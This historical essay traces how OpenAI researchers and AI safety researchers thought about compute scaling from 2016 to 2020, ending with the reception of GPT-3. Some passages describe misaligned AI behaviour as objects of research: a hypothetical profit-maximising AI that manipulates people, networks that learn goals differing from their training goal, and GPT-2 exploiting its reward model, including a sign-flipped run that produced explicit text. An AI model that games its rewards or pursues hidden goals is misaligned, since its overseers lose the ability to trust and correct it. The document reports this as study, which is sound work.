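In mid-2017, before any of these formulas had appeared, a few people at OpenAI were already arguing that AGI would require far larger computers. Their emails are a fairly good record of what they believed at the time. Interviews and court testimony add detail, but most date from 2023 or later, when the speakers had reputations and companies that depended on scaling.

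Many of the emails became public through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued in 2024, accusing the company of betraying its charitable mission. OpenAI (2024) responded in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* by publishing a selection of emails with some passages blacked out. It wanted to show that Musk had also favoured a for-profit company, so it had a reason to choose messages about expensive hardware. A forum post, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, combines these with emails from the court case. A jury found in 2026 that Musk had sued too late and never ruled on the merits, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*

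### Sutskever's emails, 2016 and 2017

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas. He thought talented people would supply those ideas and that massive clusters of computers "play a less important role".

By June 2017 he was writing that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. His reason was that a large cluster had previously let a laboratory run more experiments, but researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment 100 times bigger.

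A month later Sutskever argued that neural networks had always been the right idea and had only needed modern hardware. He noted that breakthroughs usually came from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments and switch to a bigger model when training is faster. Hardware speed therefore determined which breakthroughs were possible. He compared AI to particle physics, where cleverness cannot make up for an accelerator that is too small.

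Sutskever's view in 2017 was weaker than the scaling hypothesis. He still listed several missing ideas, such as how a system could use what it learned about one thing to learn another, and how it could adapt to unfamiliar situations. He expected people to find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware to test them. GPT-2 and GPT-3 later showed some of these abilities without a new algorithm designed to produce them, so even Sutskever had underestimated what scaling alone could do.

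He also made forecasts with dates:

| Forecast in June or July 2017 | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's program masters one-on-one Dota 2 | July 2017 | Beat the best players in August 2017 |
| Complete solution to adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) | August 2017 | Not achieved |
| Robot hand solves a Rubik's cube or does one of two other tricks | December 2017 | Rubik's cube in October 2019 |
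| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Not achieved |
| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| AIs consistently win programming contests | July 2020 | 2025 at the earliest |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Famous cases in 2026 |

Sutskever's hardware forecast was part of the problem. He expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster each year for four or five years, but the price of computation has recently taken about six years to fall tenfold.

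He also expected a different route to AGI, in which researchers would discover the algorithm by having AI systems compete in simulated worlds, facing harder opponents as they improved. His most optimistic estimate for AGI was between 2023 and 2025. In January 2018, Greg Brockman also described self-play as OpenAI's credible path. In the published passages, neither man suggested that predicting the next word might lead to AGI. In December 2018, six months after GPT-1, Sam Altman sent Musk an update that covered Dota and robot hands before language. For language, Altman hoped for short stories and "a good dialogue bot" in 2019.

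### Brockman's testimony, June 2018

Brockman was more cautious in public. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he told two House subcommittees that OpenAI expected the growth in training compute to continue. He said existing technology allowed "substantial increases" every year for at least five more years, and that OpenAI was tracking over 45 start-ups developing new AI chips. He did not know whether this would be enough for AGI, and he thought it unwise to be too confident either way.

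Brockman had given a similar answer in VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018). He said that everything OpenAI had made used simple ideas, but that nobody knew whether those ideas would keep working, and that the field was "in a bit of a fog". Five months earlier, he had told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years.

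The doubling every few months had already ended when Brockman testified, but his weaker claim about substantial increases held up better.

### Amodei and "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis"

Dario Amodei became interested in scaling at Baidu, he told Dwarkesh Patel in the 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. His job was to build the best speech recognition system he could, and he had plenty of recordings and GPUs. Unlike a postdoctoral researcher, he said, he didn't have to come up with something that looked clever and new. He tried adding layers, training for longer and adding data, and saw very consistent patterns.

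Amodei at first assumed the patterns were specific to speech. Shortly before OpenAI started in late 2015, he met Sutskever, who told him that "the models, they just want to learn". Amodei then saw similar patterns in Dota and robotics. GPT-1 convinced him that language was especially promising, because a little fine-tuning adapted one model to many tasks.

The power law in the *Deep Speech 2* paper, which Amodei co-wrote in 2015, supports the first part of this story.

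At OpenAI, Amodei wrote an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to Patel in 2026, apparently from memory. It argued that clever new techniques matter little compared with seven things:

- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that keeps working at any scale, such as predicting the next word or reaching a goal
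- normalization and conditioning (two items that Amodei gave together), which keep the numbers inside the network stable.

The date of Amodei's memo is uncertain. He said he had held the hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the memo, which suggests mid-2018. He also placed Alec Radford's work on GPT-1 in 2017, so he may have written the memo while OpenAI was still developing the model, or he may have the year wrong. Either way, he wrote it before Sutton's essay.

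The list has held up well. GPT-2 benefited from broader text, and Nvidia's enlarged versions of BERT improved only after researchers moved a normalization step. But Amodei's summary contains no exponents, and it applied equally to games, robots and language. OpenAI could not use it to decide which of them to fund or to predict what a model ten times larger would be able to do.

Amodei was also less certain than the memo's title suggests. He later said that he gave the idea about even odds in 2019. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, he said that he and his future Anthropic co-founders were among the first to recognise scaling in 2019 and 2020. The accounts are compatible if he had the hypothesis by 2018 and found convincing measurements for it later.

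### Paying for larger computers

OpenAI's first big test of scaling was Dota 2. Brockman testified in 2026 that Jakub Pachocki trained the first bot on 16 processor cores. The team then doubled the cores every week and the bot became twice as good each time, according to The Verge's trial coverage (Lawler and Lopatto, 2026), though it is unclear how anyone measured "twice as good". Brockman said the team kept "thinking this would peter out, but it never did". Sutskever's June 2017 email supports the general picture, since by then each experiment used more than 1,000 cores and adding more still helped. Six weekly doublings from 16 cores would give 1,024.

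By June 2018, OpenAI Five, the five-player version of OpenAI's Dota 2 bot, was playing 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. It beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI later estimated that training it took about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, roughly a thousand times as much as GPT-1. In those years, OpenAI used most of its compute to train systems that played games.

In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which he expected to cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million a year to run. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He also had "reason to believe" that OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware in total. OpenAI (2024) recalled a larger figure in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, writing that it had realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year. In December 2018 Musk told the founders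 to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it" and said that OpenAI had no chance of mattering without a dramatic change.

Donors had given the non-profit about $135 million in total, according to OpenAI. In March 2019 the non-profit set up OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary it controlled. The subsidiary was meant to raise capital for computing and staff, and it capped investors' returns, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). In July Microsoft invested $1 billion, about seven times the earlier donations.

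Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that even then most people at the company were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims, O'Brien reported. But Microsoft wanted to compete with Google in AI research, so it had a reason to invest even without being sure that scaling would work.

### Moravec, Legg and Branwen

Some people outside OpenAI had based forecasts on hardware long before large networks had learning curves. In 1998 Hans Moravec blamed slow progress on the computers AI researchers could afford, which by his account had hardly improved for 30 of the field's 50 years. He expected computers costing about $1,000 to reach the level of a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s and of a human in the 2020s. He thought supercomputers would reach human level sooner, but expected their owners to reserve them for work such as physics simulations. The independent writer Gwern Branwen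 describes this forecast in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

Moravec was roughly right about the price of computing power. A graphics card that sold for about $700 in 2020 had a peak speed close to 3 × 10^13 operations a second, about a third of the 10^14 that he estimated for the brain in 1998. But training GPT-3 at the card's speed would have taken about 330 years. GPT-3 arrived in 2020 because a company was willing to use a supercomputer for AI, which Moravec had not expected.

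Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also reasoned largely from the growth of computing power. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he kept to an earlier forecast for human-level AI, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. Neither he nor Moravec specified in his forecast that the method would be a large network trained on text.

In *2019 News*, an annual review, Branwen called scaling the theme of the year and cited GPT-2, the game-playing systems AlphaStar and MuZero, and Sutton's essay. Branwen argued that AGI could come from training a very large number of simple units for a long time on varied tasks, without special modules for symbolic reasoning. This was a much stronger claim than Brockman had made to Congress. Branwen still edits old pages, so the wording may have changed since.

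GPT-3 still surprised Branwen. In the 2020 essay, Branwen admits that results from models such as Megatron-LM and T5 had seemed to show the curves starting to bend, and recalls thinking that further scaling might be hard to justify once models reached 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and stayed on the trend.

### How good was the bet?

People at OpenAI had some evidence that outsiders lacked. They watched the Dota bot improve week by week, and could check whether the same thing happened with robots and text. But Baidu's learning curves, OpenAI's compute data and the scores of GPT-2's four sizes were all public by early 2019. Amodei says other researchers did not expect scaling to work because they were focused on solving their own immediate problems. In his account, a roboticist who ran short of data concluded that scaling did not work for robots, whereas Amodei looked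 at what happened within the data available.

OpenAI also had less to lose than its rivals. Branwen argued that it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, because it had no backer as rich as Google. An even chance that scaling would work was therefore more than enough reason for OpenAI to try it.

These researchers look more consistent in hindsight than they were. In his essay, Branwen asks who in 2010 would have predicted the next decade of deep learning, and names Moravec, Legg, Sutskever, Amodei and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. But Amodei told Patel that AI had seemed far away to him until AlexNet in 2012, and Sutskever still considered ideas more important than computing clusters in 2016. If robotics or self-play had led to AGI first, people would now quote different lines from the same emails. Nobody has compiled a list of researchers who were equally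 confident about methods that failed.

Odds written down in advance would be a fairer test of researchers' judgement. If Amodei gave scaling a 50% chance of working when a typical researcher gave it 5%, its success favours his judgement over the typical researcher's by a factor of ten. But Amodei reported his odds seven years later, and nobody recorded the typical researcher's. Branwen knew of no one who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively.

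Amodei told Patel in 2023 that his interest in scaling may have been random and that he had been wrong about most things. After GPT-3, for example, he suspected that adding reinforcement learning might be more efficient than making the model much larger.

### Their concern about safety

Several of these early believers worried about safety. Amodei was leading OpenAI's safety team when he measured the growth of compute. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman criticised AI experts who did not really believe they would build AGI and therefore dismissed safety. Brockman told Congress that nobody knew how hard it would be to make AGI follow its operators' values, and that any project should leave enough time to get this right.

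The researchers who expected scaling to work were also too optimistic about AI safety. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years. Researchers had still not done so by 2026.

Their plans also conflicted. Brockman warned Congress against an uncoordinated race to build AGI, and OpenAI promised in its charter to assist a safety-conscious rival that came close to building it first. But in July 2017, Sutskever had listed steps for building safe AGI that included having the best results every year and securing "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

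## What AI safety researchers studied and forecast, 2017 to 2019

Full-time AI safety researchers in these years disagreed about what kind of system AGI would be, and most of their research did not depend on the system's size. The field was small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of its main organisations, hoped to hire ten researchers over 2018 and 2019 and had added two by late 2018. Larks, a pseudonymous forum user, reviewed the field's output every December to advise donors. Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote the weekly *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), which covered new work from April 2018 onwards.

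### MIRI's theory of idealized agents

Since 2014, MIRI had studied agents in the abstract, mostly with mathematics. Standard decision theory treats an agent as separate from its environment, like a chess player looking down at a board. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than that world. It also has to reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other. MIRI called this set of problems embedded agency.

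MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it cannot explain why someone would give a 10% chance to the millionth digit of π being 7. Logical induction is a procedure for assigning such probabilities sensibly before doing the calculation. MIRI's aim was "deconfusion", its term for learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. It thought AI researchers needed this for words such as "optimization", as mathematicians had for infinity before Georg Cantor. The procedure has no practical use, and MIRI did not intend it to have one.

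In November 2018 MIRI's director, Nate Soares, announced a second line of research in *2018 update: our new research directions*. The institute would look for an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that trains neural networks, and design it to be transparent from the start. MIRI would keep most of its results private, partly in case they helped others build more powerful AI. Soares did not expect the new methods to compete with deep learning.

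Model size played no part in the theory, which was meant to apply to agents of any size. But Soares thought that gradient descent with enough computation might produce human-level intelligence without anyone understanding how it worked, as evolution had. Many of his colleagues were "somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent machine learning progress". He concluded that somebody had to find a better foundation first, because an AGI built like current systems would be "too opaque to align in practice". He also acknowledged that if deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's work would be useful mainly where it applied directly to deep learning. The staff disagreed about how likely it was that deep learning was that close.

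MIRI found its progress hard to predict. In 2016 it had expected significant progress on how an AI could learn human values and tolerate errors, and little on how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) reported that the opposite had happened. Outsiders had trouble judging the work. In *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, Larks wrote that the work required "considerable belief in their long-term vision". Still, when MIRI said in 2016 that it would move closer to mainstream machine learning, Larks had thought this was a mistake.

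### Christiano's case for working on known methods

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI in 2017, took the opposite approach. In November 2016 he argued that safety researchers should concentrate on "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built with known methods and no new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10% and knew of no convincing argument against it. He thought the previous 30 years had shown that learning algorithms with enough data and computation could do surprisingly well compared with methods that require an understanding of thought. Rich Sutton made much the same historical claim in 2019.

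Christiano expected such a system to learn by reinforcement. He imagined one trained to maximise a company's profits, which might make cheaper products but might also lobby governments and manipulate people. Nobody knew how to train it to do what its owners actually wanted. Restricting it would help only if every competitor accepted the same restrictions.

Christiano argued that even a 10% chance of prosaic AGI was enough to make work on it the field's largest area of research. He thought the work mattered most if AGI came soon, and that early AGI was more likely to be prosaic. He guessed that an hour of research was worth about ten times as much if AGI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. Researchers could also start immediately, since the learning methods already existed.

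He therefore assumed that scale might be enough, but his argument did not rely on a scaling law. He thought ideas for aligning AI depended only weakly on a network's architecture or training method. He could have used a measured exponent to judge how urgent the work was, but it would have changed little about the work itself.

MIRI's researchers thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably impossible. Christiano thought nobody had an argument rigorous enough to justify that confidence. According to *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* (2020), he believed people usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within about ten years or prove it impossible, so a few years without a solution was little evidence of impossibility. He thought even a proof of impossibility would help, because it would give developers a reason to agree not to build dangerous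 systems.

### Human preferences, debate and reward modelling

In June 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system towards goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and chooses the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

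R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the model assigns to each clip. If they are equal, the probability is 50%, and if R_A is higher by one, it is 73%. The system then learns by trial and error to earn a high predicted reward, while people continue to compare new clips. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The other tests used simulated robots and Atari games. The networks were small, and the researchers did not study the effect of network size.

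The method works only if a person can tell which behaviour is better. In May 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way round this for systems that know more than their judges. Two AI systems debate a question, each trying to expose flaws in the other's answer, and a person decides who won. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. They compared debate to a result in the theory of computation, where a judge who can check only short arguments can solve problems in the class NP with the help of one adviser, but could solve those in PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class, by watching two perfect debaters.

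Their experiment used handwritten digits, and the judge was a network that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debating programs chose them. This task is much simpler than a debate about medicine or politics. Shah reported in *The Alignment Newsletter #6* (2018) that a forum user called Vaniver played several rounds of the game with people and became more optimistic about the idea, but still worried that it worked because these were toy examples.

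In November 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind suggested using AI systems as assistants instead of opponents. Someone who wants an AI to write a novel may struggle to judge a long draft, for example, but could use other AI systems to summarise the plot or check the grammar. People would train these assistants with reward models too, and the assistants would help to train more capable systems. The plan assumed that judging work is easier than doing it, and that a model with enough capacity can learn what people want. It therefore depended partly on model size, but Leike and colleagues did not estimate how large a model would have to be.

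### AI services and learned optimization

Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute questioned whether AGI would be a single agent. In a January 2019 report, he described a future in which companies build many separate AI services, each with a limited task such as translation or chip design. Services that help with AI research would speed up the development of new ones. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could, without any one system having broad goals.

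Drexler compared neural networks with the parts of the brain that do similar jobs, and concluded that a machine performing 10^15 operations a second probably exceeded the brain's basic capacity. He used this to argue that computing power would not hold back progress, but he did not argue that enlarging a single network would make it general. GPT-2, which appeared a month after his report, did not fit his account well, because one model produced translations, summaries and answers to questions without being built for any of these tasks.

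In June 2019, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Gradient descent searches for parameters that score well, and the paper considered whether some of the networks it finds might themselves work by searching for ways to achieve a goal. That goal could differ from the one the developers trained for. Evolution, the usual example, selected people for having descendants, but people pursue things that were only correlated with having descendants, and they use birth control.

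The argument applies to any sufficiently flexible learning system. Hubinger and colleagues expected such internal goals to be more likely when tasks are varied and when training favours compact solutions. They did not say how large a network would have to be for the problem to begin, had no clear example of it in an existing network, and did not forecast how capable networks would soon become.

In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) tried to collect the field's problems and predictions in one place. They described the field as emerging and wrote about thinking of AGI "from the limited knowledge we have today". The creators of most of these projects also reasoned from limited knowledge, and they wanted arguments that would hold for many possible systems.

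### Forecasts of AGI

In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who directed Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety research, estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI by 2036, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He reached this estimate by judgement, after discussions with technical advisers, and didn't use a formula. The estimate was enough for Open Philanthropy's purposes, since a funder does not need to think AGI is likely before spending money on its risks.

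The most widely cited forecast came from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016 and published the next year. They received replies from 352 researchers who had presented papers at two leading machine learning conferences. The combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2025, and a 50% chance by 2061. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could do every occupation, and the date for a 50% chance was 2138. The questions are so similar that the 77-year gap suggests the respondents did not have settled views.

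Their forecasts for particular tasks were more useful:

| Task | 50% chance by |
|---|---|
| Folding laundry as well as a shop worker | About 2022 |
| Translating languages | 2024 |
| Writing a high-school essay | 2026 |
| Writing a bestselling book | 2049 |
| Working as a surgeon | 2053 |
| Producing and proving theorems for top mathematics journals | About 2060 |

In 2023, the blog Planned Obsolescence judged these forecasts reasonably well calibrated, but found that progress had been slower than expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. That is what one would expect if researchers had underestimated large language models in particular. The mathematics forecast now looks far too late, since AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026, although people usually chose the problems.

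Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued in October 2017 that people could not rely on forecasts like these for a warning. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with an experiment in which smoke filled a waiting room. 75% of people who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm is useful because it makes it socially acceptable to leave, and Yudkowsky thought no event would make it similarly acceptable to react to the approach of AGI. Even people working on an invention may not see it coming. By his own account, Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and he flew two years later.

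Yudkowsky gave no date for AGI. He described asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one suggested high scores on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system knows what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, results on the test improved unexpectedly, though not by enough to prove the expert wrong.

The essay influenced MIRI's plans. MIRI cited it in a 2017 fundraising post to explain its new views, and announced in the same post that it would explore more lines of research. But the essay argued that nobody would get a clear warning, which is no reason to prefer one kind of evidence to another. Baidu's learning curves, published two months after the essay, would not have met Yudkowsky's standard for an alarm, because they predicted error rates rather than what a system could do.

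### How much attention the scaling evidence received

Safety researchers noticed three of the four best-known pieces of evidence almost immediately. Shah made OpenAI's "AI and compute" a highlight of the *Alignment Newsletter* within a week of its publication in May 2018. He already knew that compute was growing fast, but called a 3.5-month doubling time over six years "huge" and saw no reason to expect the growth to stop. AI Impacts recorded the trend the same month in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), and later published the replies by Carey and Garfinkel. Shah summarised Garfinkel's reply in *Alignment Newsletter 38*. In *On AI and Compute*, the writer recalled being "blown away" by OpenAI's analysis.

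The Alignment Newsletter, the field's main digest, also highlighted GPT-2 in February 2019, 15 months before GPT-3. Shah wrote that he was surprised so much had come from only about ten times the data and parameters. He thought the results gave "a lot of support" to the idea that a model trained on diverse data with enough compute could become generally capable, which is close to the scaling hypothesis.

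The Alignment Newsletter carried a favourable summary of Sutton's essay the following month, but in its section on other progress in AI. Shah did not think Sutton's argument conflicted with Shimon Whiteson's defence of human design. In his view, researchers could build knowledge into an algorithm as long as it could still use more compute. He thought this rule would have identified much failed research in advance without ruling out convolutional networks. He objected, however, that Sutton ignored data. Compute was growing much faster than datasets, he argued, so breakthroughs were appearing in areas where the data already existed and only compute had been missing. This selection effect was a good reason not to assume that every field would respond to scale.

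Baidu's paper is the exception. It came out four months before the newsletter started, so Shah had no occasion to report it as news. When he discussed theories of scaling laws in 2021, in *AN 140 theoretical models that predict scaling laws*, he referred readers to a February 2020 issue that had covered OpenAI's paper for the empirical work.

Larks's reviews are a poorer measure of interest in scaling, because they were meant to help donors choose between safety organisations. The 2017 edition, *2017 AI risk literature review and charity*, focused more on published articles than on blog posts. Larks also considered whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written a paper anyway. Baidu's engineers would have, so the review had little reason to credit their work to AI safety.

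The newsletter's headlines show where the field's attention usually went. Shah gave most issues only a number until spring 2019, when he began to name their main subject. Of the 25 issues in the rest of that year, two had titles about model or dataset size, one on how dataset size affects robustness and the other on double descent. Three others were about rewards or human preferences, and two were about goals that arise inside trained networks. The first title about the future of deep learning at larger scale came in issue 87, after the 2020 scaling-law paper.

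Titles are a crude measure because they miss the coverage of GPT-2 and Sutton. Shah also wrote the digest alongside his own research, so an omission could mean that he was busy. In a discussion of *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he said he would keep adding links to its database but that the summaries would fall behind. The machine learning he chose to read was mostly reinforcement learning, and when he caught up on neglected papers in spring 2019, he gave that subject most of an Alignment Newsletter issue. One of the papers had found that larger networks did better even though they overfitted more. Shah guessed that in complex games the problem would be a network too small for the data, but he treated this as specific to one family of algorithms.

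### GPT-2's staged release

The public argument over GPT-2 was mostly about misuse. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions. OpenAI feared that people would use the largest to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November.

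This policy was based on the assumption that larger models are more dangerous, which OpenAI's partners tested. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories out of ten. The average was 6.07 for the second-smallest model, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI gave the small difference between the two largest models as one reason to release the full model. It had also found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had trained and published their own version, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

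Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's danger to get attention and of withholding the model from academics who could have studied it. OpenAI replied that it was testing a way of publishing that laboratories would need for more powerful systems. The dispute was about what people might do with GPT-2's text. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and its text often drifted off topic, so it could not plausibly have pursued goals of its own, and OpenAI did not claim that it could.

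### Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences

In September 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano and Amodei, applied the 2017 method to GPT-2. They wanted to test, in ordinary language, ideas such as debate, and GPT-2 could now write well enough for people to compare its answers. This is the period's clearest example of safety researchers using a large pretrained model for abilities that scale had made possible.

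People chose the best of four continuations of a text, and a copy of GPT-2 learned to predict their choices. The researchers then trained the language model to maximise

reward − β·log(π/ρ)

where π is the probability that the new model gives to its answer, ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the second term, the model could drift into strange text that happens to please the reward model. With it, an answer that has become e times as likely as before costs β points of reward.

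About 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach the model to continue stories in a cheerful tone, and people preferred its text to the original GPT-2's 86% of the time. Summarizing was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Copying kept the summaries accurate and made them easy for hurried raters to check. The reward model had learned the raters' choices, which did not quite match what the researchers wanted.

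In one run, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, while another reversal kept the text fluent. The raters had been giving very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The researchers were asleep at the time and found the result in the morning.

Ziegler and colleagues used only the version of GPT-2 with about 770 million parameters, so they did not measure whether a larger model would need fewer comparisons or be better at exploiting its raters' mistakes.

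## Why the scaling evidence changed few safety plans before GPT-3

Readers of the Alignment Newsletter in 2018 and 2019 knew about the growth of training compute, GPT-2 and Sutton's essay, but few safety researchers changed their plans because of them. GPT-3, published in May 2020, continued the same trend but had a much larger effect within months. A good explanation has to account for this difference.

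### What GPT-3 added in May 2020

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. The model had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and nearly the same design. OpenAI tested it mainly on few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains some solved examples and the model must continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. For example, a prompt might pair France with Paris and Spain with Madrid, then end with Brazil.

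OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token. It attributed the model's few-shot learning to the extreme variety of web text, which means a model can predict a passage well only by inferring from the opening what kind of text it is. Scores also rose faster with model size when the prompt included examples.

Some abilities appeared abruptly as models grew. Given 50 solved problems, the six smallest models, which had up to 6.7 billion parameters, each got less than 20% of two-digit additions right. A model with 13 billion parameters got more than half right, and the largest got all of them. Memorized answers probably explain little of this, because OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, though the search covered only two ways of writing each sum. GPT-3 also scored 65% on analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, compared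 with an average of 57% among college applicants.

The improvement in loss was much less striking. Measured in natural-log units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 and GPT-3's was 1.73, a fall of about 25%. Gwern Branwen calculated in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the loss had roughly halved, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in bits. OpenAI's January 2020 exponent for parameters implies a fall of about 30% for a model 117 times as large, if data is not a constraint. The comparison is rough because the two models were tested on different texts, but the loss fell about as much as the formula implied. Anyone who changed their mind because of GPT-3 was probably reacting to something other than its loss.

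That summer OpenAI also gave some outsiders access to the model. They could type their own prompts and read its output, and they learned things they could not have learned from benchmark scores.

### Reactions in mid-2020

nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who worked on language processing and used GPT-2 enthusiastically, called the GPT-3 paper disappointing within days of its release. In nostalgebraist's view, GPT-2 had already shown that larger Transformers do surprising things, and GPT-3 seemed to show the same thing at a larger scale. On one set of language tests, a single example in the prompt helped but further examples added little, so the model did not seem to be learning much from the examples. nostalgebraist also found the arithmetic tests odd, because anyone who can add would recognize the task well before the 50th example.

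Rohin Shah raised the same objection about the examples in his notes for the Alignment Newsletter, but he was far more impressed. He had long heard people "quietly hypothesizing" that ordinary training on sufficiently varied tasks could produce general reasoning, and he called GPT-3 "a powerful demonstration" of it. He thought it gave some support to the worries of Evan Hubinger and colleagues about trained networks, but only because it suggested that networks can learn to reason generally. He did not think it showed networks searching for ways to achieve goals of their own.

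One reader who disagreed with nostalgebraist said their confidence that language models could be scaled up further had risen from about 60% to 90%, and their estimate of the chance of some sort of transformative AI within five years from about 20% to 30%. Although the second change was small, the reader said the result had "changed my gut". Before GPT-3, the reader had heard of the earlier results but still suspected that some unknown obstacle would stop the trend.

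The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later discussed how a powerful system can seem more real to people when they encounter it than when they read a forecast of it, even an accurate one. He argued that people who can predict that AI will improve should worry about it in advance.

Others were undecided. The blogger Scott Alexander's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (10 June 2020), also released by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, drew on comments by both Gwern and nostalgebraist and described the discussion as still in its early stages. Some strong reactions went too far. In July one forum writer expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. Nine months later no company had announced one, and the writer called the post "shrill".

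The effect on safety research was clearer over the next year or two. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a later essay by a sceptic, describes widespread worry among safety researchers about an arms race and earlier AGI, and says that MIRI had publicly shifted towards aligning Transformers because of OpenAI's work. It quotes Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later worked at Anthropic, writing in July 2021 that "prosaic alignment might be the only kind we get". The sceptic thought the field was focusing too much on Transformers, which might soon be replaced by another design. GPT-3 had scored only 35% on conceptual physics questions where guessing would give 25%, and the sceptic doubted that such models could find rules that hold beyond their training data.

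### Loss and abilities

The simplest explanation for the weak response before GPT-3 is that the curves measured loss, and nobody knew which abilities a model would have at a given loss. If this was the main obstacle, researchers should have reacted to demonstrations rather than formulas, and in mid-2020 they largely did. Gwern thought GPT-3's scores on standard tests such as LAMBADA would not have led a reader to expect the quality of its writing.

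Gwern also gives an example of how little an important ability can change the average loss. A model that does not understand pronouns has to guess whether "Janelle ate some ice cream, because…" continues with "he" or "she". Guessing between two options adds one bit to the loss on average. The full sentence has 73 characters, so perfect understanding of the pronoun lowers the average loss by only 0.014 bits per character. Reasoning errors that occur once in many pages affect the average far less.

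In principle, this also suggests that a low enough loss requires understanding, because a model cannot predict difficult passages without it. Gwern knew this argument before GPT-3 and had never found it convincing. Reaching that loss might have required more text than exists, models far too large to build, or an entirely different design. Researchers could have used the scaling formulas to estimate how fast the loss would fall, but not to work out how low it had to be for a model to understand text.

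This explanation fits Baidu's 2017 paper and OpenAI's formulas of January 2020 well. It fits GPT-2 less well, since its range of abilities impressed Shah in February 2019. But GPT-2 was poor at most tasks, so a researcher could accept the trend and still expect useful language models to be many years away.

### The expected cost

Some people thought the growth of compute could not last long enough to matter. If cost was the main reason few safety plans changed, we would expect safety researchers to have discussed prices before GPT-3 and changed their plans when they learned that it was affordable. Ryan Carey's calculations and the later prediction of an AI winter show that people did discuss the cost. Gwern also stressed that GPT-3 had cost only about $5 million, very little by the standards of government science.

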